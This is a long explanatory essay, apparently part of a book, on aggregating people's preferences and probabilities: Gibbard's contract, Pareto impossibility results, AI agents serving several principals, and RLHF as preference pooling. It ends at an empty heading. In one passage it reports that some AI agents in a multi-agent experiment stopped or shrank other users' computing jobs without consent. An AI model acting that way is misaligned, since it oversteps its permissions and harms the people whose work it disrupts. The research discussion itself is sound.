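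Jay, for example, thinks a big funeral isn't worth wanting for its own sake, even for someone like Ida. He can still treat her view as reasonable and look for terms that don't assume he is right. But the definition of "reasonable" doesn't settle which views he should accommodate. If he decides that Ida's view is unreasonable, he is still using the word correctly, but he is planning differently from someone who would accommodate her.

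Gibbard mentions two agreements that Ida and Jay might reach. They could agree to treat a big funeral as being in a person's interests only if that person cared about it when alive. Or they could adopt a scheme like Rawls's, which gives both of them good prospects for income and opportunities, and lets Ida have her funeral if she or others will pay for it. He thinks they probably ought to agree on something like the second, but says that neither follows from his arguments. The right terms would depend on how widely people's views differ, how many people hold each view, and what happens when people are forced to act against their convictions. He would be surprised if a formula from game theory could settle the terms.

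Gibbard's result therefore helps with Rawls's problem only where people agree more about what matters in life than Rawls expected. Even so, Gibbard maintains that any arrangement without a common goal-scale is self-frustrating, and that anyone could reject an arrangement for that reason. The second agreement, under which Ida saves for her funeral and Jay spends his money on other things, seems to be self-frustrating in this sense, yet Gibbard thinks they probably ought to accept it.

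Gibbard also allows that people might reasonably reject his argument for a common goal-scale, even if they ought to accept it. If a contract has to be one that nobody could reasonably reject, it is unclear why these people couldn't reasonably reject the goal-scale too. Gibbard says only that it may be best to live with them on some other basis that they will accept.

People who agree on values, and all want to advance everyone's interests, can still disagree about what would advance them. Gibbard suggests that they might settle on a basic structure for society that none of them thinks is best, so that they can proceed despite their disagreement.

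### Why one set of probabilities is hard to find

Disagreement about facts also affects Gibbard's proof that an undominated result ranks highest on some common goal-scale, because he assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities. In the appendix he asks what happens if they don't, cites a discouraging result from Broome's *Weighing goods* (1991), and leaves the consequences for further inquiry.

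Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%. A planner who has to choose for both of them wants to rank prospects coherently, using one probability of rain.

1. Take prizes that matter only to Ann. She is indifferent between 10 units if it rains and 8 units for certain, and Bob doesn't care which she gets.
2. If the planner has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's probability of rain must be 80%, unless Ann's interests have zero weight.
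3. The same reasoning about prizes that matter only to Bob gives a probability of 20%, unless Bob's interests have zero weight.
4. The planner can't use both probabilities, so at least one person's interests must have zero weight.

If the planner must also side with Ann whenever she prefers one option and Bob is indifferent, and with Bob in the reverse case, then neither weight can be zero and no coherent ranking is possible.

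Economists have proved much more general results. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required the group to respect unanimous beliefs and to make Pareto-optimal choices, meaning undominated ones. They proved that the group can then form its beliefs only by a dictatorial procedure. (This is the same Zeckhauser who devised the roulette case.)

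Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, required the planner to satisfy Savage's conditions, as the individuals do, and to respect their unanimous preferences. If the planner has to follow only unanimous strict preferences, the result is a form of dictatorship, in which the planner must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values. If the planner must also respect shared indifference and side with anyone whose preference nobody else opposes, as in the full example of Ann and Bob, no planner can meet all the requirements. Both results depend on technical conditions, which roughly ensure that people's beliefs and values differ enough.

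Allowing people's probabilities to be vague might avoid the conflict. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) studied a model in which each person considers a range of probabilities plausible. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well on every probability in the range. The planner can then give everyone some weight, provided that at least one probability falls within everyone's range.

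Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found a less encouraging result when some probabilities can be more plausible than others. The planner must then ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure for rain is 50% and Bob's is 51%, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

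These theorems don't refute Gibbard's result, because he dropped the condition that social choice be coherent. If people can use lotteries, any undominated result still maximizes some weighted sum of their expectations. But that sum adds Ann's expectations, calculated with her probabilities, to Bob's, calculated with his. Gibbard wanted people to agree to always do what offers the best prospects on one scale, and Ann and Bob can't do that together if they disagree about what the prospects are.

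### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The conflict would disappear if society could sometimes ignore a unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that it can, using the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each man, winning is worth 1, dying −5, and not fighting 0. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But one man will win and the other will die, so their combined value will be 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, which is worse than the 0 they would get by not fighting.

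The two men can both want the duel only because they disagree about the facts. Let *p* be the chance that the first man wins. The duel is worth 6*p* − 5 to him, which is positive only if *p* is greater than 5/6. It is worth 1 − 6*p* to the second man, which is positive only if *p* is less than 1/6. So no single probability makes the duel worthwhile for both.

Gibbard's two routes to a utilitarian contract lead to opposite conclusions about a rule against duelling. The rule looks wasteful on the third lecture's test, since each man expects to do better on his own goal-scale without it. Behind the veil of ignorance, each man would be equally likely to be either duellist. Whatever he thought about who was the better shot, he would expect ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2 from a duel, so he would choose the rule. If he later complained about it, "You'd have agreed" would be a good retort.

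The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life and welcomes that. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it.

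Mongin argues that anyone who judges on society's behalf needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The only reasons available are those behind people's preferences, and here they conflict. The agreement therefore gives an international organization no reason to fund the bridge, but no reason to oppose it either. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

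Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the old way of life to end but dislike making the poor more comfortable, and sentimentalists have the opposite preferences. If each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, everyone will support the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement shouldn't bind society either.

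This seems to prove too much, because ordinary trade also depends on people wanting different things. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a more plausible test. They point out that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them must be wrong, which doesn't follow when only their tastes differ, since tastes can't be wrong. They count one option as better for everyone only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief could justify all those preferences. An exchange of apples for pears can pass this test, but the duel fails it.

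Gibbard can't adopt this line unchanged, because he thinks people can be mistaken about what to want as well as about facts. He could treat a liking for pears as a taste, but Ida and Jay's disagreement about funerals is a disagreement in planning, and he allows one of them may be wrong.

Broome rejects the Pareto principle altogether, calling it "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences with the general good. He thinks we should link either preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or each person's good with the general good. The duel fits this diagnosis, since both men prefer it but it can't be good for both. Gibbard could follow Broome in the second lecture, but in the third he doesn't use the notion of a person's good, so he would have to say whose probabilities determine whether a contract is wasteful.

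### Where society's probabilities could come from

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society must respect a unanimous preference between options only when everyone agrees how likely each option's outcomes are. They prove that society's values are then a weighted sum of individual values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The probability weights add up to 1, but ensuring that they are all positive requires further conditions. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and counts the duel as a loss.

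Averaging people's probabilities restores a common scale, but it can discard evidence. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10%, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. A person who drew white answers 10%, the chance that the other also drew white. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number was certainly even.

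The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. Mongin connects this with the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. People should therefore share what they know before anyone averages their opinions. If they reason correctly and still disagree after sharing, they must have started from different probabilities.

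Another option is to leave out people's own probabilities. Mongin describes a school of economists who apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, such as Peter Hammond, whose work on coherence Gibbard relies on. In their approach, a planner combines people's values for those outcomes and then uses its own probabilities. This would give Gibbard a common scale, but these economists don't say how the planner should arrive at the probabilities, and the parties to a contract would have to settle that too.

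Vague shared beliefs don't always prevent spurious unanimity either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one state of the world, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70. In the other, the payoffs are reversed. Under the status quo, both get 0. Both consider any probability of the first state between 20% and 80% plausible. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to Ann if that probability is 80%, and 10 to Bob if it is 20%. But in either state, the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total.

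Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society must share every such refusal, then in most cases one person's values decide everything. They avoid this by making society follow a shared refusal only when people's tastes don't conflict. Society must then consider a wide range of beliefs. For every way of picking one plausible probability from each person, that range must include some weighted average of those probabilities. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), applies reserved judgment to choices with known probabilities.

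### An agent that settles bets

One could design an agent to carry out such agreements instead of rejecting them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how an AI system, or any other agent, should act for several principals with different beliefs. They assume that the principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, where each principal evaluates policies by their own values and probabilities.

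In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

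A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice has between a third and two thirds of the total weight, the robot always splits the cake. If she has more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if she has less than a third, Bob does. Gibbard objects that separate aims are self-frustrating, but here the objection applies to his own proposal, because Alice and Bob would each expect to do worse, by their own probabilities, with an equally weighted common goal-scale than with the bet.

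Critch and Russell prove that the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy have to change as the agent observes the world. To find a principal's current weight, the agent multiplies the starting weight by the probability which that principal gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with a weight of ½ each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot's options score as follows:

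| | Equal weights | Weights after a red cake |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The disagreement has to be fairly large to change the robot's choice in this example. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the ratio after a red cake would be 3 to 2. Splitting the cake would still score 20, while giving it all to Alice would score only 18, so the robot would split it.

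The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities using evidence. The agent acts as if it were unsure whether the world works as Alice believes and only her values count, or works as Bob believes and only his values count. Each observation makes one of these possibilities more likely. But when the principals share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes and the agent follows Harsanyi's formula.

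The shifts can become extreme. If Alice and Bob gave 0.9 and 0.1 to a second observation as well, the ratio of their weights would be 81 to 1. A principal who gave zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all weight, since later accurate predictions could not raise a weight of zero.

### Whether the losers could object

Suppose the cake is red and Bob gets nothing. If he knowingly accepted the policy, the obvious answer to his complaint is that he expected to gain from it. He actually agreed, which in one way is better than the imagined agreement in the "You'd have agreed" retort. But that retort fails here, because behind the veil, where he is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, the bet is worth 15 whatever the colour of the cake, and an even split is worth 20.

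The bet also fails the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose. Alice gains from it only if the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3, so no shared belief could justify both preferences. If the robot's designers worked out the policy from Bob's beliefs without asking him to bet, he has a strong complaint, because they relied on his mistake to give Alice his half of the cake.

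Critch and Russell limit their claim in ways that help with this problem. They assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. They recommend research on helping principals share information first, and suggest that contracts might work better if the bets in them were explicit. They also note that the principals must stay willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Bob has a reason to withdraw once his weight has fallen to a ninth of Alice's, and if Alice expects him to, she can't count on the 27 that made the policy attractive to her.

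Gibbard asked when people should be able to reject the terms they live under, and the timing matters here too. Before the robot sees the cake, neither Alice nor Bob wants to reject the policy. Afterwards Bob does, and his complaint is stronger the more things the new weights affect. On Gibbard's account, avoiding suffering is one of Bob's interests, and a wrong guess about a cake doesn't change that. He could accept an explicit bet over dessert and still reasonably reject an agent that gave his health a ninth of the weight it gave Alice's because he lost the bet.

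## One AI system acting for many people

The robot in the cake example needed shifting weights only because Alice and Bob disagreed about the facts. When principals share the same probabilities, a simpler argument applies. It is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out before criticizing it, and cite Critch and Russell and Abram Demski (2018) as sources. It has four premises:

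1. Each person has coherent preferences, so a utility scale represents how they rank prospects.
2. The AI system has coherent preferences too.
3. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the system. This is the prospective Pareto condition.
4. Everyone assigns the same probabilities.

By Harsanyi's second theorem, the system's scale must then be a weighted sum of the individual scales, with weights that don't depend on the options.

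Critch and Russell also prove a version without the second premise. They assume that the principals want an undominated policy and that the agent can choose between policies at random. The weights then follow as in the appendix to Gibbard's lectures.

The mathematics is nearly the same as Gibbard's, but in his contract every person adopts the common scale, whereas here only the AI system adopts the combined aim and people keep their own. Troilus and Diomedes could use a system that gives their hopes equal weight while each still wanted to win, so Lenman's and Williams's objections to changing people's aims mostly no longer apply.

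| Premise | Gibbard's contract | One AI system for many people |
|---|---|---|
| Scales in the sum | Goal-scales, which already make room for other people | Utility scales, which may include spite |
| Who acts on the sum | Everyone | Only the system |
| Reason to avoid waste | Anyone could reasonably reject a wasteful contract | All the principals would prefer a different system |
| Coherent social choice | Not needed, so the weights may change with the options | Needed if the weights are to stay fixed |
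| Compliance | Everyone keeps the contract and knows that others will | The system follows its policy, and people let it |
| Coordination | People must fit their plans together | One system makes one plan |
| Shared probabilities | Needed | Needed, or the weights shift as Critch and Russell describe |
| Who counts | Everyone who lives under the contract | Whoever the designers treat as a principal |
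| Knowledge of people's aims | Taken for granted | Learned from what people say or choose |

The first row matters because Gibbard's goal-scales put great weight on not killing anyone, while ordinary preferences don't have to. If Diomedes would enjoy seeing Troilus suffer, a system that adds up everything people want will count his enjoyment as a reason to hurt Troilus.

### What a single agent makes easier

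Suppose a rescue robot stands on the riverbank in place of the father. It has no child in the water, so it can save the two children in the near canoe without struggle. Gibbard excuses the father on the grounds that people can't make an agreement they would be too weak to keep, but that excuse doesn't apply to the robot.

Compliance can still fail if the engineers can't make the robot follow the agreed scale, or if the fathers can override it. Before the accident, both fathers would want a robot that neither could override, but during it, a father who saw his own child drowning would try to override it.

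Coordination also becomes easier. Each of the ten villagers in the boulder's path had to trust the other nine to push, but one system that controls ten machines can make them all push. When fairness calls for a lottery, the system can toss a single coin, unlike the couple who toss separate coins and end up apart.

There is now some experimental evidence about this advantage. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one AI agent that served every user, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five AI models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. There were four simulated settings:

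- researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs;
- programmers want their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline;
- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups of friends or travellers place a joint order or booking.

The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

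| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. When agents couldn't send messages, teams in the computing setting fell to 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for four of the five models.

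These results don't clearly support Gibbard's claim that separate aims are self-frustrating. He means that people end up with prospects that are worse on *everyone's* scale, whereas the experiments mostly measure totals, which can rise even when someone loses. In the computing setting, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher.

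The coordinator also differs from a team in two ways, since it is a single agent and it serves everybody. Isolating the effect of separate aims would require a team of agents that all served every user. Much of what went wrong looks more like the villagers' problem than the fathers'. As teams in the computing setting grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the joint orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. When it hadn't read the message, its failure to act on the request wasn't evidence of a rival aim.

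Paliskara and colleagues could often repair the teams without merging the agents. In the software setting, they told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader, who first announced which fix to drop. The teams then reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator. This repair supports Gibbard, because it gave the agents a common ranking. At the clinic, however, the agents needed only firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, again above the coordinators. When the software blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request on a second attempt in 73% of the runs it had failed, compared with 46% when nothing changed. The last two repairs are more like the limited agreements that Troilus and Diomedes might make than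 like a common goal-scale. They also depend on someone with the authority to set the rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that many shared workspaces have nobody in that position.

### Who counts, and for how much

Gibbard's contract covers everyone who has to live under it, whereas Critch and Russell's principals are only those who obtain the agent together, such as two companies or two states. Suppose one policy is worth 5 to each of two companies and −20 to the people who live beside their factory, while another is worth 4 to each company and 0 to the neighbours. Both companies prefer the first policy, so the prospective Pareto condition requires the agent to prefer it too. The neighbours could reasonably reject this policy, but the sum that the agent maximizes doesn't include their interests. The designers therefore have to decide whose interests to include before they can apply the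 theorem.

Even with the right people in the sum, its form settles little. Suppose a system acts for two groups and can bring about three results, worth (10, 0), (6, 6) or (0, 10) to them. The scores depend on the weights and units:

| Result | Equal weights | Weights of 3 and 1 | Equal weights, second group's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | **10** | **30** | **10** |
| (6, 6) | **12** | **24** | **24** |
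| (0, 10) | **10** | **10** | **30** |

The system chooses the second result with equal weights, the first with weights of 3 and 1, and the third if the second group's numbers are three times as large. All three choices satisfy the theorem. If the weights add up to 1, the system chooses the even result only when each group's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

As with Ida and Jay, a group's own choices can't show whether its best result should count as 10 or 30. Harsanyi's argument for equal weights doesn't help a developer until someone has put both groups on a common scale.

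### Why people may misreport what they want

People who have adopted a common goal-scale have no reason to lie about their interests, because they all want the same overall result. The principals of an AI system still want different things. The second group can get 10 instead of 6 by tripling the numbers it reports, if it knows that the system gives both groups equal weight. If both groups triple their numbers, the result is even again. But a group that stays honest while the other exaggerates gets nothing, so both have a reason to exaggerate.

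Gibbard discusses Nozick's related worry about "utility monsters", people who make themselves so sensitive to income that a utilitarian contract would give them most of it. He replies that a wise system would consider incentives and not reward people for arranging to suffer if they aren't rich. Even if someone credibly threatens to hold his breath until he gets a million dollars, the system shouldn't pay. This is a sensible policy towards threats, but a system that discounts strong claims because they might be strategic will also fail some people whose need is real.

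Limiting the numbers people can report doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five colleagues share a scheduling assistant that has to choose one of three meeting times. It uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a time 2 points for each first-place ranking, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. Three colleagues rank the times A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. But if the two who prefer B pretend to rank the times B, C, A, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

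Gibbard is famous among economists for proving that this weakness is nearly universal. The result, from Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in a paper of 1975. It concerns any rule that selects a single option from people's rankings without using chance. At least one of the following must be true:

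- in some situation, someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking;
- one person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible results;
- the rule can never select more than two different options.

Gibbard derived this from a broader theorem about game forms. A game form specifies which outcome follows from what everyone does, but not how much anyone values the outcomes. He proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player, whatever they value, a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. The theorem therefore also covers systems that collect scores or record what people click on. Users who know that an assistant learns from their clicks can click strategically.

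Chance helps only a little. Suppose the assistant draws one ballot at random and follows its first choice. Nobody can gain by lying, but the draw can leave everyone with worse prospects than another option would. If three options are worth (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) to two people, the draw gives each an expected value of 5, while the second option gives each 6 for certain. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that if there are at least three options, and a scheme based on rankings both prevents profitable lying and always selects a lottery that nobody could improve for everyone, then the scheme is a dictatorship. The case for aggregation starts from the prospective Pareto condition, which rules out choosing a lottery that could be improved for everyone.

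These theorems show that lying would benefit someone in some possible situation, not that it would do so often. One user among a million will rarely change the result, and has to guess what everyone else is reporting. An organized group, or a company with many accounts, has a much better chance of gaining by lying.

### What training on pooled comparisons does

Chatbot developers seldom ask people for a utility scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a "reward model" to predict which response people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers designed the method for a single person's judgments, but developers nearly always pool comparisons from many people.

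Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, here the average probability that a response wins against the others. The people who compare responses therefore have the same incentive to misreport as the five colleagues. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training as strategyproof if no labeler can expect to get a chatbot they like better by labeling according to false preferences. It also includes a weaker standard that allows a small, limited gain from lying.

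Comparisons can mislead even when people make them honestly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value each by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

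Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. The order comes out right if people's differences act like the same random noise on every response. The researchers also note that giving less weight to strong preferences is sometimes good, since a small group may have extreme preferences that would be dangerous to satisfy.

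Pooling can also combine answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

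Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility pooled training can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, people sometimes make mistakes when comparing two responses, more often when the responses are close in value.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose a fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Their choices are noisy, so they pick the response they value more in 99.3% of comparisons when the values differ by 1, and in 62% when they differ by 0.1. A then wins 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 38%, or about half, of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of their comparisons with each other, so the data give no reason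 to single out A. But A has an average utility of 0.2, and the others each have 0.08.

A method that picks at random among many responses will therefore usually get about 40% of the best average. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee much more at this noise level. With several comparisons per person, a better method might detect the minority, though many standard voting rules would not.

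RLHF can do worse, because developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started from, and its distortion can then grow exponentially as people's choices become less noisy. In an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a chatbot whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other permitted chatbot. This method has the best possible guarantee, with a distortion of about 2.5 at the noise level in the example. These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much the users of any actual chatbot lose.

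A statistical argument also supports adding up utilities. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so they can't show where a person's scale starts. Suppose one response is worth 1 to Ann and 5 to Bob, and another is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. The first has the higher sum, 6 to 5, and the second has the higher product, 6 to 5. If we add 10 to all of Ann's numbers, the first still has the higher sum, but it now has the higher product too, 55 to 36. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, guarantees the same best policy for every set of utilities that fits the data. This result supports the form of Harsanyi's conclusion without any premise about morality, but it doesn't determine the weights either.

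### Objections to aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers should aggregate preferences at all. Their practical objection is that the preferences developers collect often don't measure anyone's welfare. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but this doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write them. If most of the people who label harmful content don't notice some form of discrimination, giving every label equal weight will teach the system to overlook it. Developers may do better to give copyright holders a veto, or to rely more on the people a harm would affect.

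A utilitarian can accept all of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule for combining data from the standard for judging which rule is best, and everyone might do better under a rule that includes vetoes. Gibbard made the same distinction when he described the common goal-scale as a standard for choosing a moral code.

They also argue that no single system could work out how to satisfy humanity's preferences as fully as possible. Like a central planner, it would have to gather information about what everyone wants and coordinate production across the world. Markets spread that work among many people and can be far more efficient. This is a strong objection to building one system to run everything, but it has less force against a scheduling assistant for five people. It is also not an objection to the standard itself, since someone who wants to maximize total welfare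 could favour markets for this reason.

The political objection is harder to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think nobody able to build an impartial system for all humanity would have an incentive to do it, because companies need to raise money and governments put their own countries first. A developer who claimed to be building one would gain enormous power, and a "tyranny of creator values" would probably result. Gibbard's argument doesn't address this risk, because he asks what people would agree to if everyone kept the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people negotiate separate standards for different kinds of AI system, which self-interested parties might have reason to accept.

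Their foundational objections are to the premises about coherence and comparison. They deny that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, and suggest building systems whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task. Such a system might not apply the same weights to every choice, but it would still use weights, because Critch and Russell's version of the argument doesn't depend on the system being coherent.

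Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are closer to Gibbard on comparing people's interests than their criticism of utilitarianism suggests. They accept that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask, but say that utility theory can't provide the moral justification such judgments need. Gibbard agrees, since he treats these comparisons as part of planning how to live together.

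The most serious objection is that many people have no complete scale. Someone may be unable to say, even after thinking hard, whether it would be better to take a job abroad or stay near her parents. If a small pay rise wouldn't settle the matter, she isn't indifferent between the options, and no single number represents how she values each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her understand the choice and then leave it to her. That works when the decision mainly affects her, but a system that has to allocate one budget among many people can't leave the decision to each of them separately.

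## Setting an AI system's target by hypothetical or actual agreement

Before an AI system can allocate such a budget, someone has to choose the standard it will follow. Developers who wanted to choose it in the way people would choose Gibbard's contract would have to do five things:

1. include everyone the system will affect, whether or not they use it;
2. ask what each person would choose behind the veil of ignorance;
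3. put different people's interests on a common scale;
4. agree on the probabilities of what the system's choices will bring about;
5. make sure that the system keeps to the standard, and that people know it will.

People can't actually negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, so developers have to use a weaker substitute. They can try to work out what people would agree to, or ask people to reach an actual agreement under ordinary conditions.

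### Simulating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain how an AI system could work out what people would agree to. They build on a psychological theory that people making moral judgments aim at what everyone involved would agree to, but usually rely on shortcuts because negotiating everything would take too long. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and computing power.

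The system tries to approximate an agreement that self-interested people would join freely because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. Nobody deceives, manipulates or coerces anyone in reaching it, and in the ideal case the parties also have perfect information and unlimited time. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by the product of people's gains, as in the Nash bargaining rule.

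This measure gives more to people who have better alternatives to an agreement. If two people have 10 units to divide and nothing to fall back on, the rule gives them 5 each. But if the second person could get 4 units elsewhere, the rule gives the first person 3 and the second 7, because each then gains 3 over their alternative, and 3 × 3 is the largest possible product of their gains. Gibbard objects to this dependence on bargaining position, since people behind the veil wouldn't know who had the good alternative.

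Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would still work if the Nash rule were replaced with another standard, such as the greatest total benefit or terms that nobody could reasonably reject. A developer could therefore use their shortcuts to approximate Gibbard's contract.

The shortcuts simplify how people reach an agreement, what they agree about, or both:

| What the agreement is about | People negotiate | The system simulates a negotiation | The system reuses an earlier result |
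|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | A citizens' assembly discusses a policy | "Virtual bargaining": model what each person wants and would accept | Follow the most similar precedent |
| How much weight each person gets | A public health body decides how to share limited resources | Work out how much weight an action would seem to give each person | Use stored weights, perhaps equal ones |
| A rule for similar cases | A legislature passes a law | "Universalization": ask what would happen if everyone acted on the rule | Follow the stored rule |

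Gibbard's common goal-scale belongs in the middle row, where people settle how much each person's welfare counts and the system then maximizes the weighted sum. For Gibbard, the contract is such a scale, whereas Levine and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a shortcut for when a full negotiation would take too much effort.

### Deciding when to spend more effort

The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

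(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

The burden of simulating a negotiation includes computing time and the trouble of asking people questions. Suppose an assistant schedules a laboratory for two researchers. The rule "first come, first served" gives each a gain of 2, for a product of 4. In 10% of cases, an exception would give them gains of 3 and 4, for a product of 12, and a simulated negotiation would identify those cases. The simulation raises the expected product by 0.1 × (12 − 4) = 0.8, so the assistant should run it if the burden, measured in the same units, is less than 0.8.

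The formula has a weakness that the Nash rule alone lacks. Doubling all the second researcher's numbers doubles the products, so the Nash rule still ranks the arrangements in the same order. But the simulation now raises the expected product by 1.6. If the simulation costs 1, the assistant should follow the simple rule on the first scale and run the simulation on the second, although nothing about the researchers has changed. The system therefore has to measure people's gains and its own costs in a common unit, which is the kind of comparison the Nash rule seemed to avoid. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and say that researchers still have to model the costs.

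### What the tests measured

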